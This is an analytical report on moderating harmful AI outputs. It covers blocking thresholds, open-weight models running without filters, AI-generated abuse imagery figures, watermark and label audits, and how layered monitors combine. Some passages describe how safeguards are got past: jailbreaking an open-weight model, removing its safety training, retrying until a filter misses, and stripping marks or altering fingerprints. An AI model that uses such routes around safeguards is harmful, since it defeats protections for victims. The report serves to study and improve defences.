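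The percentages don't establish that, because the researchers couldn't tell whether the platform, the page's owner or the author had deleted a comment, and because much of what platforms may reasonably remove, such as spam, is legal. The think tank also suggests that heavy fines under German law may have made platforms overcautious. Yet comments on the German Facebook pages disappeared about half as often as those on the French ones (0.58% against 1.19%), although on YouTube the German rate was higher. In *Moderating Hate or Moderating Rights?* (2025), Alkiviadou, who works for the same think tank, also blames short removal deadlines.

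### The civil-liberties objection

A moderation system that is accurate on average can still have a high error rate for particular groups. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, York and McSherry (2026) argue that automation handles language and context badly, and that its mistakes fall disproportionately on people who are already marginalised. They accept that it can spare human moderators from disturbing material and might become more accurate. They also cite a Human Rights Watch warning that removals of extremist content may be destroying evidence of serious crimes without anyone knowing.

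Their second article, *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay—Accountability Must Keep Pace* (2026), adds that systems have repeatedly misclassified LGBTQ+ content as sexually explicit. It also cites leaked Meta documents showing that software for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts "77 percent of the time". This presumably means that 77% of the Arabic posts it deleted were nonviolent, since deleting 77% of all nonviolent Arabic posts would have left few of them online. Precision for Arabic would then have been 23%. Meta's current average precision of about 91% is much better, but it covers all languages, so precision in one of them could still be as low as 23%.

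EFF wants software to help human moderators rather than replace them, and wants people to decide appeals. Meta is moving towards more automation. It says that in one test, its newest language models detected accounts impersonating celebrities better than its existing software and human reviewers did. *AI social media content moderation. What could possibly go wrong?* (WorldbyStorm, 2026) quotes an article reporting that Meta employees told The Guardian the change is causing mistakes with potentially sweeping political consequences. One test on impersonation and the employees' reports are not enough to show whether mistakes are becoming more common overall.

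EFF's demands are about platforms, but some are further from being met at generation. If a platform removes an EU user's post, the user has a right to a reason and an independent review. A user whose prompt is blocked may get a standard notice, and outsiders have no deleted posts to count. Each mistake may do less harm at generation, but a pattern of mistakes against one group would be harder to discover.

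Those who accept more false alarms for severe harms argue that missed cases also have victims. Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with platforms more often when they had left a reported post up (63%) than when they had removed one (52%). For posts reported as hate speech, it disagreed 70% of the time. A filter that stops a user from making a nude picture of a classmate harms the user much less than allowing the picture would harm the classmate. Meta applies a version of this reasoning when it searches proactively for illegal and severe violations but waits for reports of many milder ones.

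The reply is sound for fake nudes and weapons instructions, where a mistaken refusal usually does little harm. It is weaker for terrorism, which is also a severe category, because the Arabic posts that Meta's software deleted were mostly harmless, and some posts of this kind may be news or evidence. The number of errors to accept therefore depends on how much harm each error does as well as on how severe the category is.

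### Setting the threshold

A simple rule takes account of both. Let p be the probability that an item is harmful, H the harm that acting would prevent if it is, and C the cost of acting if it isn't. On average, acting does more good than harm when

p × H > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as

p > C / (C + H)

The threshold for blocking an answer depends on how much harm a mistaken refusal does compared with a bad answer that gets through. Suppose a mistaken refusal does 1 unit of harm and a mildly offensive answer does 4. The filter should then block answers that are more than 20% likely to be offensive, because 1/(1 + 4) = 20%. If the answer might instead contain weapons instructions that would do 10,000 units of harm, the threshold falls to about 0.01%. If the answer might only be mildly offensive but the user needs medical help, so that a mistaken refusal does 16 units of harm, the threshold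 rises to 80%.

The rule also gives a rough test of the two filters in the first example. The filter with a 0.05% false-positive rate blocks about five harmless exchanges for each harmful one, and the filter with a 0.38% rate blocks 40. Most people would accept 40 refused chemistry questions to keep one person from learning how to make a nerve agent, but few would accept them to prevent one rude poem. Because this test averages over all flags, a filter can pass it even if its least certain flags do more harm than good. The provider should therefore set the threshold by looking at borderline cases.

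A mild action justifies a lower threshold if it does much less harm when mistaken and still prevents a fair share of the harm from the post. Suppose a fabricated news post would do 100 units of harm. Immediate removal prevents all of it but does 10 units of harm if the post is genuine. A label prevents 30 units but does only half a unit of harm if the post is genuine. Labeling is better than doing nothing when the probability that the post is fabricated is above 1.6%, and removal is better than doing nothing above 9%. But removal is better than labeling only above 12%, so the platform should label posts between 1.6% and 12% and remove those above 12%.

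Gao and colleagues recommend warnings instead of blocks where possible, which makes sense for doubtful requests from novelists and artists. But a warning on a working nerve agent recipe would prevent almost none of the harm, so their recommendation is no reason to use one there. Anthropic's probe sends an exchange to a second classifier, which is milder than a warning, so the threshold for doing that can be very low.

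Delay raises the threshold, because H includes only the harm still to come. If late removal of the fabricated post prevented only 21% of the harm, about the share of engagement that Facebook's removals prevented before the Capitol attack, the threshold for removing it would rise from 9% to 32%. However, the platform should also have more evidence by then.

Measurement alone can't determine H and C, because they depend on how much people value free expression and fear particular harms. *Public attitudes on content moderation and freedom of expression*, a survey by the German research institute bidt, found that people in Sweden, Greece, the United States and Germany put more emphasis on free expression, while those in South Africa, Brazil and France leaned towards stronger moderation. Any single threshold a company uses worldwide will be too strict for some of these countries or too lenient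 for others.

The rule also requires p to be a real probability, but a filter's raw score may not be one. If a score of 0.9 corresponds to a 90% chance of harm in English but a 23% chance in Arabic, using the same cut-off for both treats Arabic speakers much more harshly. The company has to check its scores against human judgements in each language and adjust the cut-off where the two differ.

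## Harmful outputs that no provider's filter sees

A provider's filter can't stop a picture made with another tool, however well the provider sets its threshold. Coverage is the share of harmful outputs of a given kind that are checked by a filter the model's developer controls. If coverage is 40%, even filters that missed nothing could prevent at most 40% of those outputs.

The share of harmful outputs that providers' filters never see is hard to measure, because a finished picture or message often doesn't show which tool made it. The best figures are for fake nudes. On one anonymous forum, most of the fake nudes came from models that anyone can download and run without a filter.

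### Running a model without its filter

When someone uses ChatGPT or Claude, the model and its filters, which are usually separate programs, run on computers the provider controls. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets the model without the filters, and the developer doesn't receive the prompts or outputs.

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) observes that most closed models available through an online interface come with safety mechanisms such as input and output filters, while developers who build on open models have to assemble their own. A company that runs an open model for its customers may well add filters, but somebody who wants to make fake nudes at home has no reason to.

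Developers can also train a model to refuse harmful requests, and this training comes with the download. But users can remove a released model's safeguards, and nobody can recall the model, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Some users don't need to remove them. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past a Chinese open-weight model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. They work at Anthropic, which sells competing closed models.

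People also share small add-on files that teach a general image model to draw a particular person or sexual act, and they can make these files on an ordinary laptop. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove child abuse imagery from the internet, found 202 of these files on a single dark web forum in December 2025 (IWF, *Harm without limits*, 2026). A developer who kept abuse images out of the training data therefore can't assume that the model will remain unable to produce them.

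### How far open-weight models lag

The better open-weight models become, the more harm people can do with outputs that no provider filters. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far these models lag behind closed ones by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached each open-weight model's score on a general index of AI ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

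This measure of lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi's lag was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

The lag is longer in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October analysis for Epoch AI, found that the best open-weight model scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

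The estimated gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind where the test questions were public, but eight to ten months behind where they were private. Developers may have tuned their models to the public questions, in which case the shorter estimates understate the gap. Companies also keep some of their strongest models private, so these comparisons of public models leave them out.

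These months matter only for harms that need the newest models. If only closed models can help someone break into a well-defended network, and providers filter every way of using those models, their filters cover nearly all such help until an open model catches up. Defenders can use this time to find vulnerabilities. Fasano and colleagues report that trusted security teams with early access to one of Anthropic's models found more than 10,000 in critical software before attackers had a similar model.

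The largest open-weight models also need hardware that few people own, so many users would have to rent it from a cloud company, which could refuse them. Neither the lag nor the hardware requirement protects much against fake nudes, which people have made for years with models that run on a home computer.

### Child abuse imagery

IWF calls open-source models "the tool of choice" for offenders who generate child abuse imagery. Its analysts have seen people on dark web forums warn each other against cloud services such as xAI's Grok Imagine, because the provider might keep records that identify them. Some forums ban members who try to use such services for this purpose. Providers' filters probably cover very little of what these communities generate, but IWF gives no percentage. It also can't observe models that people keep offline or exchange over encrypted networks.

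IWF's counts measure how much material its analysts find. According to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, AI made 4,586 of the 449,298 abuse images that IWF recorded in 2025, or about 1%. IWF also found 3,443 AI-made videos, up from 13 the year before. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* notes that open-source video models became much more widely available in 2025, but also that the count depends on where analysts look and what the public reports. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports that IWF found 6,310 AI-made images in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025.

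Reports to NCMEC give a different impression, because many of them come from companies that can observe their users. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* breaks down more than 400,000 AI-related reports from 2025:

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Using AI on an abuse file, with no text prompt included | 145,000+ |
| Trying to generate abuse material by uploading a file and writing prompts | 30,000+ |
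| Abuse material in AI training data | 12,000+ |
| Generating or possessing AI-made abuse material | 7,000+ |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000+ |
| AI involved, but too little information to know how | 200,000+ |

The 30,000 reports of attempted generation show that many people ignore the forums' advice and try services that can report them. But nobody can calculate coverage from the table, because half the reports omit how the person used AI and a model running offline produces no report.

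The 1.5 million AI-related reports for 2025 are an even larger number but weaker evidence. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* explains that 1.1 million of them came from Amazon and contained nothing investigators could act on. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, blames the reporting form, where one checkbox covers old abuse images in training data, newly generated ones and text prompts asking for them.

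Companies often don't identify material as AI-generated, so they can rarely record which model made it. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC staff labelled more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies labelled just over 11,000.

### Fake nudes, political fakes and scams

The clearest figures come from 4chan, an anonymous message board. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) traced AI-made sexual images and videos posted there to the models that made them. Two versions of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, made 42.4% of the images in the study's "scene synthesis" category, and Flux, another open-weight family, made 15.3%. Wan, an open-weight video model, made 66.5% of the videos.

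Stable Diffusion and Flux together made 57.7% of those images. The remaining 42% or so, and about a third of the videos, could have passed through the filter of a closed model's developer. The true shares may be lower, because the remainder could include other open models, or somewhat higher, if some people used Stable Diffusion, Flux or Wan through a filtered website run by the developer.

Many people who make fake nudes use a "nudify" service rather than swapping techniques on 4chan. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) counts more than 200 of these tools, built on open-source models. Their owners could add filters, but they sell the pictures that a filter would block.

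Other people ask a chatbot for sexualised images. Grok's developer could have filtered all of those that Grok's account posted on X. Many of them showed women in swimwear, so they aren't directly comparable with the images on 4chan. Even so, there were so many that the share of all sexualised images that a provider could have filtered must have been far higher at that time than the 4chan figures suggest.

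The evidence shows that providers' filters check some political fakes and scam material, but not how much. OpenAI has caught propagandists and romance scammers using its models, but investigating its own accounts can't show how much similar material people made elsewhere. The studies of misleading posts on X counted AI-made fakes but didn't measure what share a developer's filter had checked. An ordinary open model can write a romance scammer's messages, so scammers would probably not lose much if they lost access to the best closed models.

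### Hosting sites, payment firms, search and app stores

Someone a provider's filter can't stop may still need a place to find the model, a way to pay for a service, or a search engine to find one. The companies that supply these can act even though they never see the prompt.

Hosting sites store models for other people to download. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that sites such as Hugging Face and Civitai have hosted almost 35,000 model variants designed for deepfakes, most of them sexual. These variants have few innocent uses, so removing one is easier to justify than removing a general image model.

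*Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) describes a harder case, GPT-4chan, a model that a researcher had trained on posts from 4chan's far-right politics board. He used it to post more than 30,000 messages there and uploaded it to Hugging Face. Hugging Face's chief executive at first offered to keep it online if the researcher added disclaimers and switched off the feature that let visitors try it in a browser, but staff later blocked it completely. One user objected that "a model is a tool", and other people might have used it to study or detect hate speech. Providers also have to judge ambiguous requests, but they can do so one at a time, while a hosting site has to make a single decision that covers every future use of the model.

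A hosting site can scan outputs only while it is running the model, as Hugging Face did with its browser feature. Once a user has downloaded the model, neither the site nor the developer can see its outputs. Sites also encourage developers to build safety systems into the models they upload, but Gorwa and Veale call many of these systems "quite flawed". For downloaded models, then, a site's main power is deciding what to host, and it can't take back copies that people already have.

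Payment firms have more influence over businesses. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* names Visa and Mastercard among the companies that let deepfake sellers make money, and counts more than 1,700 paid creation services alongside the nudify tools. Cutting off card payments could hurt these sellers, though some would turn to cryptocurrency. A cutoff would not affect people who exchange free models on forums.

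Search engines and app stores mainly help new users find deepfake tools. Google has consistently listed these tools at the top of its results, according to the same study. Removing those results would affect new users most, because experienced users already have the addresses. An app store can remove a nudify app, but the same service may still be available through a website.

Lawmakers can also target the model itself. A UK bill that IWF expected to become law in spring 2026 would outlaw making, possessing or supplying an AI model designed to generate child abuse images. Police could then act on an offline model found on a suspect's computer, even if they found no images.

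### Do blocked users go elsewhere?

Sceptics argue that stricter filters achieve little because they only move users to other tools. The best example in their favour is what happened after the hosting site Civitai banned models depicting real people in April 2025. The news outlet 404 Media found that users had saved more than 5,000 models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, as *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* recounts.

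This shows that the supply can survive a ban, but it is little evidence about demand. A small group of enthusiasts could have moved 5,000 files, and the number of files doesn't show how many of Civitai's ordinary visitors followed them. Most of the popular nudification websites were still open the day after the EU ban took effect, so people had alternatives, but this doesn't show how many used them.

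Other evidence suggests that many people give up. The number of images from Grok's public account fell sharply after X restricted the tool in January 2026. Some users probably moved to Grok's private app, where outsiders couldn't count their images, so the fall overstates how many stopped. Many people also seem to give up after social media bans, since users who moved to another site became much less active.

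By contrast, a stricter filter on Grok can't displace the offenders on the dark web forums IWF studied, because they already avoid Grok. Fear of detection still keeps them from using the newest commercial models, so they have to wait for open ones to catch up. But when someone moves from a monitored service to an offline model, their activity there no longer produces reports that might lead the police to them. A provider should therefore report serious attempts as well as block them.

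Whether a filter works therefore depends heavily on who wants the output. As an invented example, take 1,000 casual users and 1,000 determined users, each of whom wants one harmful picture. All of the casual users and one in ten of the determined users ask a provider's model, and its filter blocks them all. A tenth of the blocked casual users and four-fifths of the blocked determined users then get the picture elsewhere.

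| | Mostly casual group | Mostly determined group |
|---|---|---|
| Casual users | 700 | 100 |
| Determined users | 300 | 900 |
| People who ask the provider's model | 730 | 190 |
| People who never get the picture | 636 | 108 |

Coverage is 73% in the mostly casual group and 19% in the other, which is the most that any filter at generation could prevent. Displacement lowers the actual effect to 64% and 11%. The filter is already perfect in this example, so making it stricter wouldn't improve either result.

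The ceiling can be much lower if determined users also produce more. If each determined user wanted ten pictures and each casual user still wanted one, the filter would prevent only 19% of the pictures in the mostly casual group and 3% in the other. Counting pictures can exaggerate the difference, because ten fake nudes of the same woman don't necessarily do ten times as much harm as one. The count is a better measure of harm for propaganda, where each new fake may reach new people.

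Filters also miss some of the content they check. Czerwinsky and Macdonald (2026), in *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors*, argue that AI-made extremist content often escapes moderation because the rules target obvious names and slogans, explicit propaganda or attack plans. They want AI companies and social media platforms to share what they learn about such material, but expect many niche websites won't take part. An extremist who makes a video with an offline model and posts it on one of those sites may avoid every monitor that a large company runs.

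## Combining monitors, with a worked comparison

A provider's filter can't check pictures that people make with other tools, and a platform often removes a post only after most of its audience has seen it. People who want to combine monitors accept both criticisms but reply that no single monitor has to catch every harmful output.

The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) calls this approach defence in depth and draws it as slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but whatever gets through one will probably be stopped by another. The slices are training that limits what a model will do, filters that run while people use it, tools such as watermarks that trace its outputs afterwards, and society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

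Combining monitors can also let each one be less strict. A provider working alone has to guess from a prompt whether a picture of the mayor is satire or a smear. If a platform will check the few such pictures that spread, the provider can mark and deliver the doubtful ones, and refuse only requests such as undressing a real woman. This fails if each company relaxes because it expects the other to act.

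### When two monitors miss the same things

Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of harmful pictures. If their errors are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other, the second monitor misses 10% of the pictures that got past the first, so together they miss 1%. If they miss exactly the same pictures, together they still miss 10%.

Real monitors usually fall in between, because some pictures are hard for any monitor to judge. Suppose a set of 1,000 harmful pictures contains 900 obvious ones and 100 disguised ones, and each monitor misses 18 of the obvious pictures and 82 of the disguised ones, or 10% of the total. Even if the monitors' errors are independent within each group, both will miss about 67 of the disguised pictures and hardly any of the obvious ones. Together they miss 6.8% of the total, almost seven times the 1% found by multiplying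 their miss rates.

The Microsoft experiment on filter placement offers a rough check of whether real filters' errors are independent. Of the 46 harmful answers to the Microsoft prompts, the input filter alone let through 16 and the response filter alone let through 30. If the errors had been independent, about 10 would have got past both (46 × 16/46 × 30/46), but 12 did. On ToxicChat, independent errors would have left seven or eight harmful answers, but about 11 remained. The numbers are small, but both results suggest that the filters' errors overlapped somewhat.

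Attackers can increase the overlap in what the monitors miss by searching for their weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues cite research showing that even several layers of defense can fail against attacks designed to break each one.

A second monitor therefore helps most when it uses different evidence from the first. Two image classifiers with similar training may both pass the mayor's picture because it looks like an ordinary photograph. Her complaint that the meeting never took place doesn't depend on how the picture looks.

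### How false alarms add up

Each extra monitor that can block content by itself brings its own false alarms. If two monitors each wrongly flag 1% of harmless pictures, together they wrongly flag 2%, or less if they make some of the same mistakes.

A company can avoid this by blocking only what both monitors flag. If the monitors' errors are independent, false alarms fall to 0.01%, but the pair misses 19% of harmful pictures because a miss by either monitor lets a picture through. Anthropic's two-stage weapons filter limits false alarms in a similar way.

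A provider and a platform can't easily require both of their monitors to flag a picture before it is blocked, because the platform never receives the pictures that the provider blocks. Their false alarms therefore add up, and the platform may still remove a satirist's post after the provider's filter has let the picture through.

### Marks that travel with the picture

Monitors can also share information. A provider can mark its outputs, mainly with content credentials or watermarks, so that a platform can recognise them. Content credentials are a signed record in a file's metadata that can state that AI made the content. The signature makes tampering evident, but software can remove the whole record. A watermark is a subtle pattern in the pixels, sound or choice of words, so it is harder to separate from the content. Bengio and colleagues warn that people can forge or remove both kinds of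 mark.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted, concludes that no single technique is currently good enough for most content that can spread online. Companies that sign the code generally have to add both signed metadata and an invisible watermark to images, audio and video. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and very short text needs neither.

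Marks help least with outputs that filters never checked, because someone who runs an open-weight model at home may be able to leave out both the mark and the filter.

### Whether platforms read the marks

Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, posted 516 AI-made images and videos on five platforms for its first audit, in October 2025. The platforms labelled 169 of them (33%). In Indicator's March 2026 audit, LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third, while Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images. Some of the failures began at generation, since Meta didn't seem to be adding content credentials to pictures from its own AI tool. By contrast, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models, according to IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body.

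In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on 21 September with ten generators and four platforms. They detected machine-readable marks in 15 of their 17 files.

| Platform | Uploads labelled within 24 hours |
|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 |
| X | 7 of 17 |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 |
| Total | 36 of 59 (61%) |

YouTube failed to label OpenAI's video this time, although it had labelled all OpenAI content in March. The platforms also stripped most of the original marks from the uploaded files, so a picture that someone downloads and posts elsewhere may lack them. The marks that OpenAI's and Google's checking tools detect survived, which supports using more than one kind of mark.

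Files straight from a generator are an easy test. The researchers also examined 500 existing posts by hand, 400 of them found with keywords such as "flood", "war" and "trump". Those 400 included 43 deepfakes, and only 14 (33%) had a platform's AI label. The typical deepfake in the full sample had 160,000 views. Labels can also be easy to overlook, since 40% of those on Instagram appeared only in the post's description, which takes one or two clicks to open. The sample doesn't represent everything on these platforms, and the researchers counted realistic fakes whether or not they were harmful.

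Rijsbosch and colleagues cite research suggesting that labelling only some AI content can make people more likely to believe misleading AI content that isn't labelled. Platforms can also wrongly label a real photograph as AI-made. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal against this mistake.

### Who has to mark and label

EU law puts firmer duties on generators than on platforms. The AI Act's duty to mark AI-made content began on 2 August 2026 for new systems, and providers that break it face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Businesses and other professional users must also visibly disclose deepfakes. People acting privately are exempt, though they may post a large share of the deepfakes on social media.

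Providers don't have to sign the code of practice, but signing gives them a recognised way to show that they comply. By 18 November, the European Commission had listed 103 signatories to the code's section on marking, including Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Grok's developer, xAI, was not on the list, although the Grok files in the September test carried metadata and content credentials.

The Digital Services Act lists labelling as one way the largest platforms can reduce risks, but doesn't require it. The Commission's election guidelines recommend that labels stay on content when people reshare it on the same platform, as *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) explains.

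From 1 January 2027, *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* will place a stricter duty on large platforms, which must not knowingly strip standard provenance data, to the extent that keeping it is technically feasible. That would address one of the failures in the September test.

### Shared fingerprints and account review

Fingerprints of known pictures can help where marks can't, because they work whichever tool made the original.

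Victims' reports can also help generators. NCMEC runs a service called Take It Down, separate from the US law of the same name. It lets people who appear in nude images taken before they turned 18 register a fingerprint of an image without handing over the image. In a letter to a US senator, OpenAI said it checks image uploads to all its products against these fingerprints, except for customers that meet strict conditions for an exemption. A victim's report can therefore stop someone from uploading the same picture to an AI tool and altering it.

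Account review helps when one user makes many attempts. Suppose someone asks for 20 harmful pictures and the filter misses 10% of such requests, so two pictures get through on average. If the provider closes the account after the third blocked request, the average falls to about one picture for every three such users. The gain is smaller if users open new accounts.

An automatic rule like this would also catch innocent people. If the filter wrongly blocks 0.05% of harmless requests at random, someone who makes 1,000 of them has about a 1.4% chance of three or more false alarms. A toxicologist's chance would be much higher, because the filter would probably keep blocking the same kind of harmless request. A person should therefore review the account before the provider closes it.

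Marks could make these reviews easier to start. The code encourages providers to record more detail in the metadata. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* lists the AI system, the provider and the time of generation among the details in an earlier draft of the code. A platform that removes a harmful picture could then alert the right provider, whose staff could look for the account used to make it.

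### A simple comparison

For harm through spread, four quantities allow a rough comparison of a filter, a platform and the two together:

- **u** is the share of harmful outputs that no provider's filter covers.
- **m** is the share of covered harmful outputs that the filter misses.
- **c** is the share of harmful posts that the platform finds.
- **v** is the share of a post's reach that its removal prevents.

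With a filter alone, all the harm from uncovered outputs remains, along with the harm from covered outputs that the filter misses:

harm left by the filter = u + (1 − u) × m

A platform prevents a share v of the harm from each post it finds, so it prevents c × v of the total:

harm left by the platform = 1 − c × v

If the platform works equally well on whatever the filter lets through, the harm left by both is the product:

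harm left by both = [u + (1 − u) × m] × (1 − c × v)

The filter prevents (1 − u) × (1 − m) of the harm. The platform alone therefore does better than the filter alone when

c × v > (1 − u) × (1 − m)

Suppose filters don't cover 40% of harmful outputs (u = 0.4) and miss 10% of the rest (m = 0.1), and the platform finds 80% of harmful posts (c = 0.8). The table gives the share of harm that remains.

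| Monitors in use | Slow removal (v = 0.27) | Fast removal (v = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 46% | 46% |
| Platform alone | 78% | 24% |
| Both | 36% | 11% |

The lower v is the middle of the range that Edelson and colleagues measured on Facebook, and the higher one comes from Truong and colleagues' simulation of removal within nine hours, which was probably too optimistic. Both describe social media posts in general, so AI fakes may differ. The other values are illustrative, and c may be generous. When Rijsbosch and colleagues checked their 75 deepfakes again after two to four weeks, only four were gone, though many of the others may not have broken any rule.

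With these values, the platform alone beats the filter alone only if removal prevents more than 67.5% of a post's reach (0.54 ÷ 0.8). If the platform finds fewer than 54% of harmful posts, it does worse than the filter even if it removes them instantly.

The formula can also show which improvement would help most. With slow removal, the two monitors together leave 36% of the harm. A perfect filter would lower that only to 31%, because 40% of the outputs would still be uncovered. Doubling the share of reach that removal prevents would lower it to 26%, and halving the uncovered share would lower it to 22%. A company that has filtered its chatbot but not its app may therefore prevent more harm by covering the app than by refining the filter.

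Fingerprints can raise v. Suppose half of a picture's reach comes from copies that people post after the platform removes the original. If each removal prevents 27% of the reach, v is 0.27. If fingerprints block all those copies at upload, v rises to about 0.64, and the two monitors together leave 23% of the harm instead of 36%.

The filter can also reduce the platform's workload, an effect the formula ignores. Suppose people try to make 1,000 equally harmful pictures, and the platform's reviewers can find and remove only 400. Without the filter, they remove 40%. The filter lets only 460 pictures through to the platform, so the same reviewers can remove 87% of them. If each removal prevents 95% of a picture's reach, 8% of the harm remains, whereas the formula would give 29% if c stayed at 40%.

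### Three kinds of harmful output

If all the harm happens on delivery, the filter still leaves u + (1 − u) × m, and adding a platform changes nothing. If only a share d of the harm happens on delivery, the two together leave

[u + (1 − u) × m] × [1 − (1 − d) × c × v]

The next table applies this to three cases. Both values of v are the same as before, c is still 0.8, and the other inputs are invented. In cells with two figures, the first is for slow removal and the second for fast.

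| Output | Harm on delivery (d) | Not covered (u) | Missed by filter (m) | Left by filter | Left by platform | Left by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous instructions | 100% | 20% | 5% | 24% | 100% | 24% |
| Sexualised image of a real person | 50% | 60% | 10% | 64% | 89% or 62% | 57% or 40% |
| Fabricated news photograph | 0% | 40% | 70% | 82% | 78% or 24% | 64% or 20% |

The low u for dangerous instructions depends on few open-weight models being able to give equally useful help. If they catch up and u rises to 80%, the same filter leaves 81% of the harm. The next layer then has to be a measure such as screening DNA orders, though Bengio and colleagues say there is little concrete evidence of how well most such measures work against AI risks. If screening stopped half of the harm that got past the filter, the 24% left at the low u would fall to 12%. Mistaken refusals usually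 do so little harm by comparison that the filter can have a very low threshold, though some legitimate researchers will need another way to get answers.

For the sexualised image, neither monitor is enough alone. The u of 60% is close to what the 4chan study suggests, but it would be far lower for pictures from a popular chatbot such as Grok. A provider can refuse these requests with little effect on honest users, and a platform can use fingerprints to stop copies. The platform needs to be more careful with removals, because a wrongful one could cost an adult performer some of her income.

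The filter has a high miss rate for the fabricated photograph because the provider can't tell whether the event happened and doesn't want to refuse satirists and film-makers. Here even slow removal does slightly better than the filter. But removal can suppress real news if the platform is wrong, so a label may be the better first step. In the earlier example, a label that halved resharing cut the reach of the mayor's picture by two-thirds. If a platform labelled only 33% of such pictures, as in the sample of existing deepfakes, 78% of the harm would remain. If it labelled 61%, the rate for fresh uploads, 59% would remain. Both figures assume that the label is there from the start and halves resharing.

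### When the assumptions fail

The original example assumes that the two monitors' errors are independent, that outputs the filter covers do as much harm as those it doesn't, and that users don't adapt. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the two monitors can do much worse than the 36% and 11% in the first table.

The two monitors' errors would be correlated if the platform relied on marks. Suppose the platform still finds 80% of all harmful posts, but 90% of those from covered tools and only 65% of those from other tools. With fast removal, the platform alone still leaves 24% of the harm, but the two monitors together leave 16% instead of 11%, because the platform is now best at finding pictures that the filter would mostly have stopped anyway. With slow removal, the combined figure rises only from 36% to 38%, because the platform prevents less harm whether or not the errors are correlated.

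Outputs from uncovered tools may also do more harm, because determined users are more likely to choose those tools. If each does three times as much harm as a covered output, two-thirds of the harm comes from outputs the filter doesn't cover. The filter alone then leaves 70% of the harm instead of 46%, and both monitors together leave 55% with slow removal or 17% with fast removal. The platform monitor alone would prevent more harm than the filter alone if removal prevented more than 37.5% of a post's reach, down from 67.5%.

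Users can adapt by trying again. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* found that skilled attackers could get past models' safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of about 7% per attempt would produce that result. In the original example, a filter that misses 10% of single requests would let 27% of users through within three attempts, leaving 56% of the harm. This is one reason to count a user's repeated attempts together.

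Other users will switch tools. If half of the blocked users get an equally harmful picture elsewhere, the filter alone leaves 73% of the harm, and the two monitors together leave 57% if removal is slow or 18% if it is fast. Users can also get around the platform by altering the picture until its fingerprint no longer matches or by posting it on a site that doesn't check.
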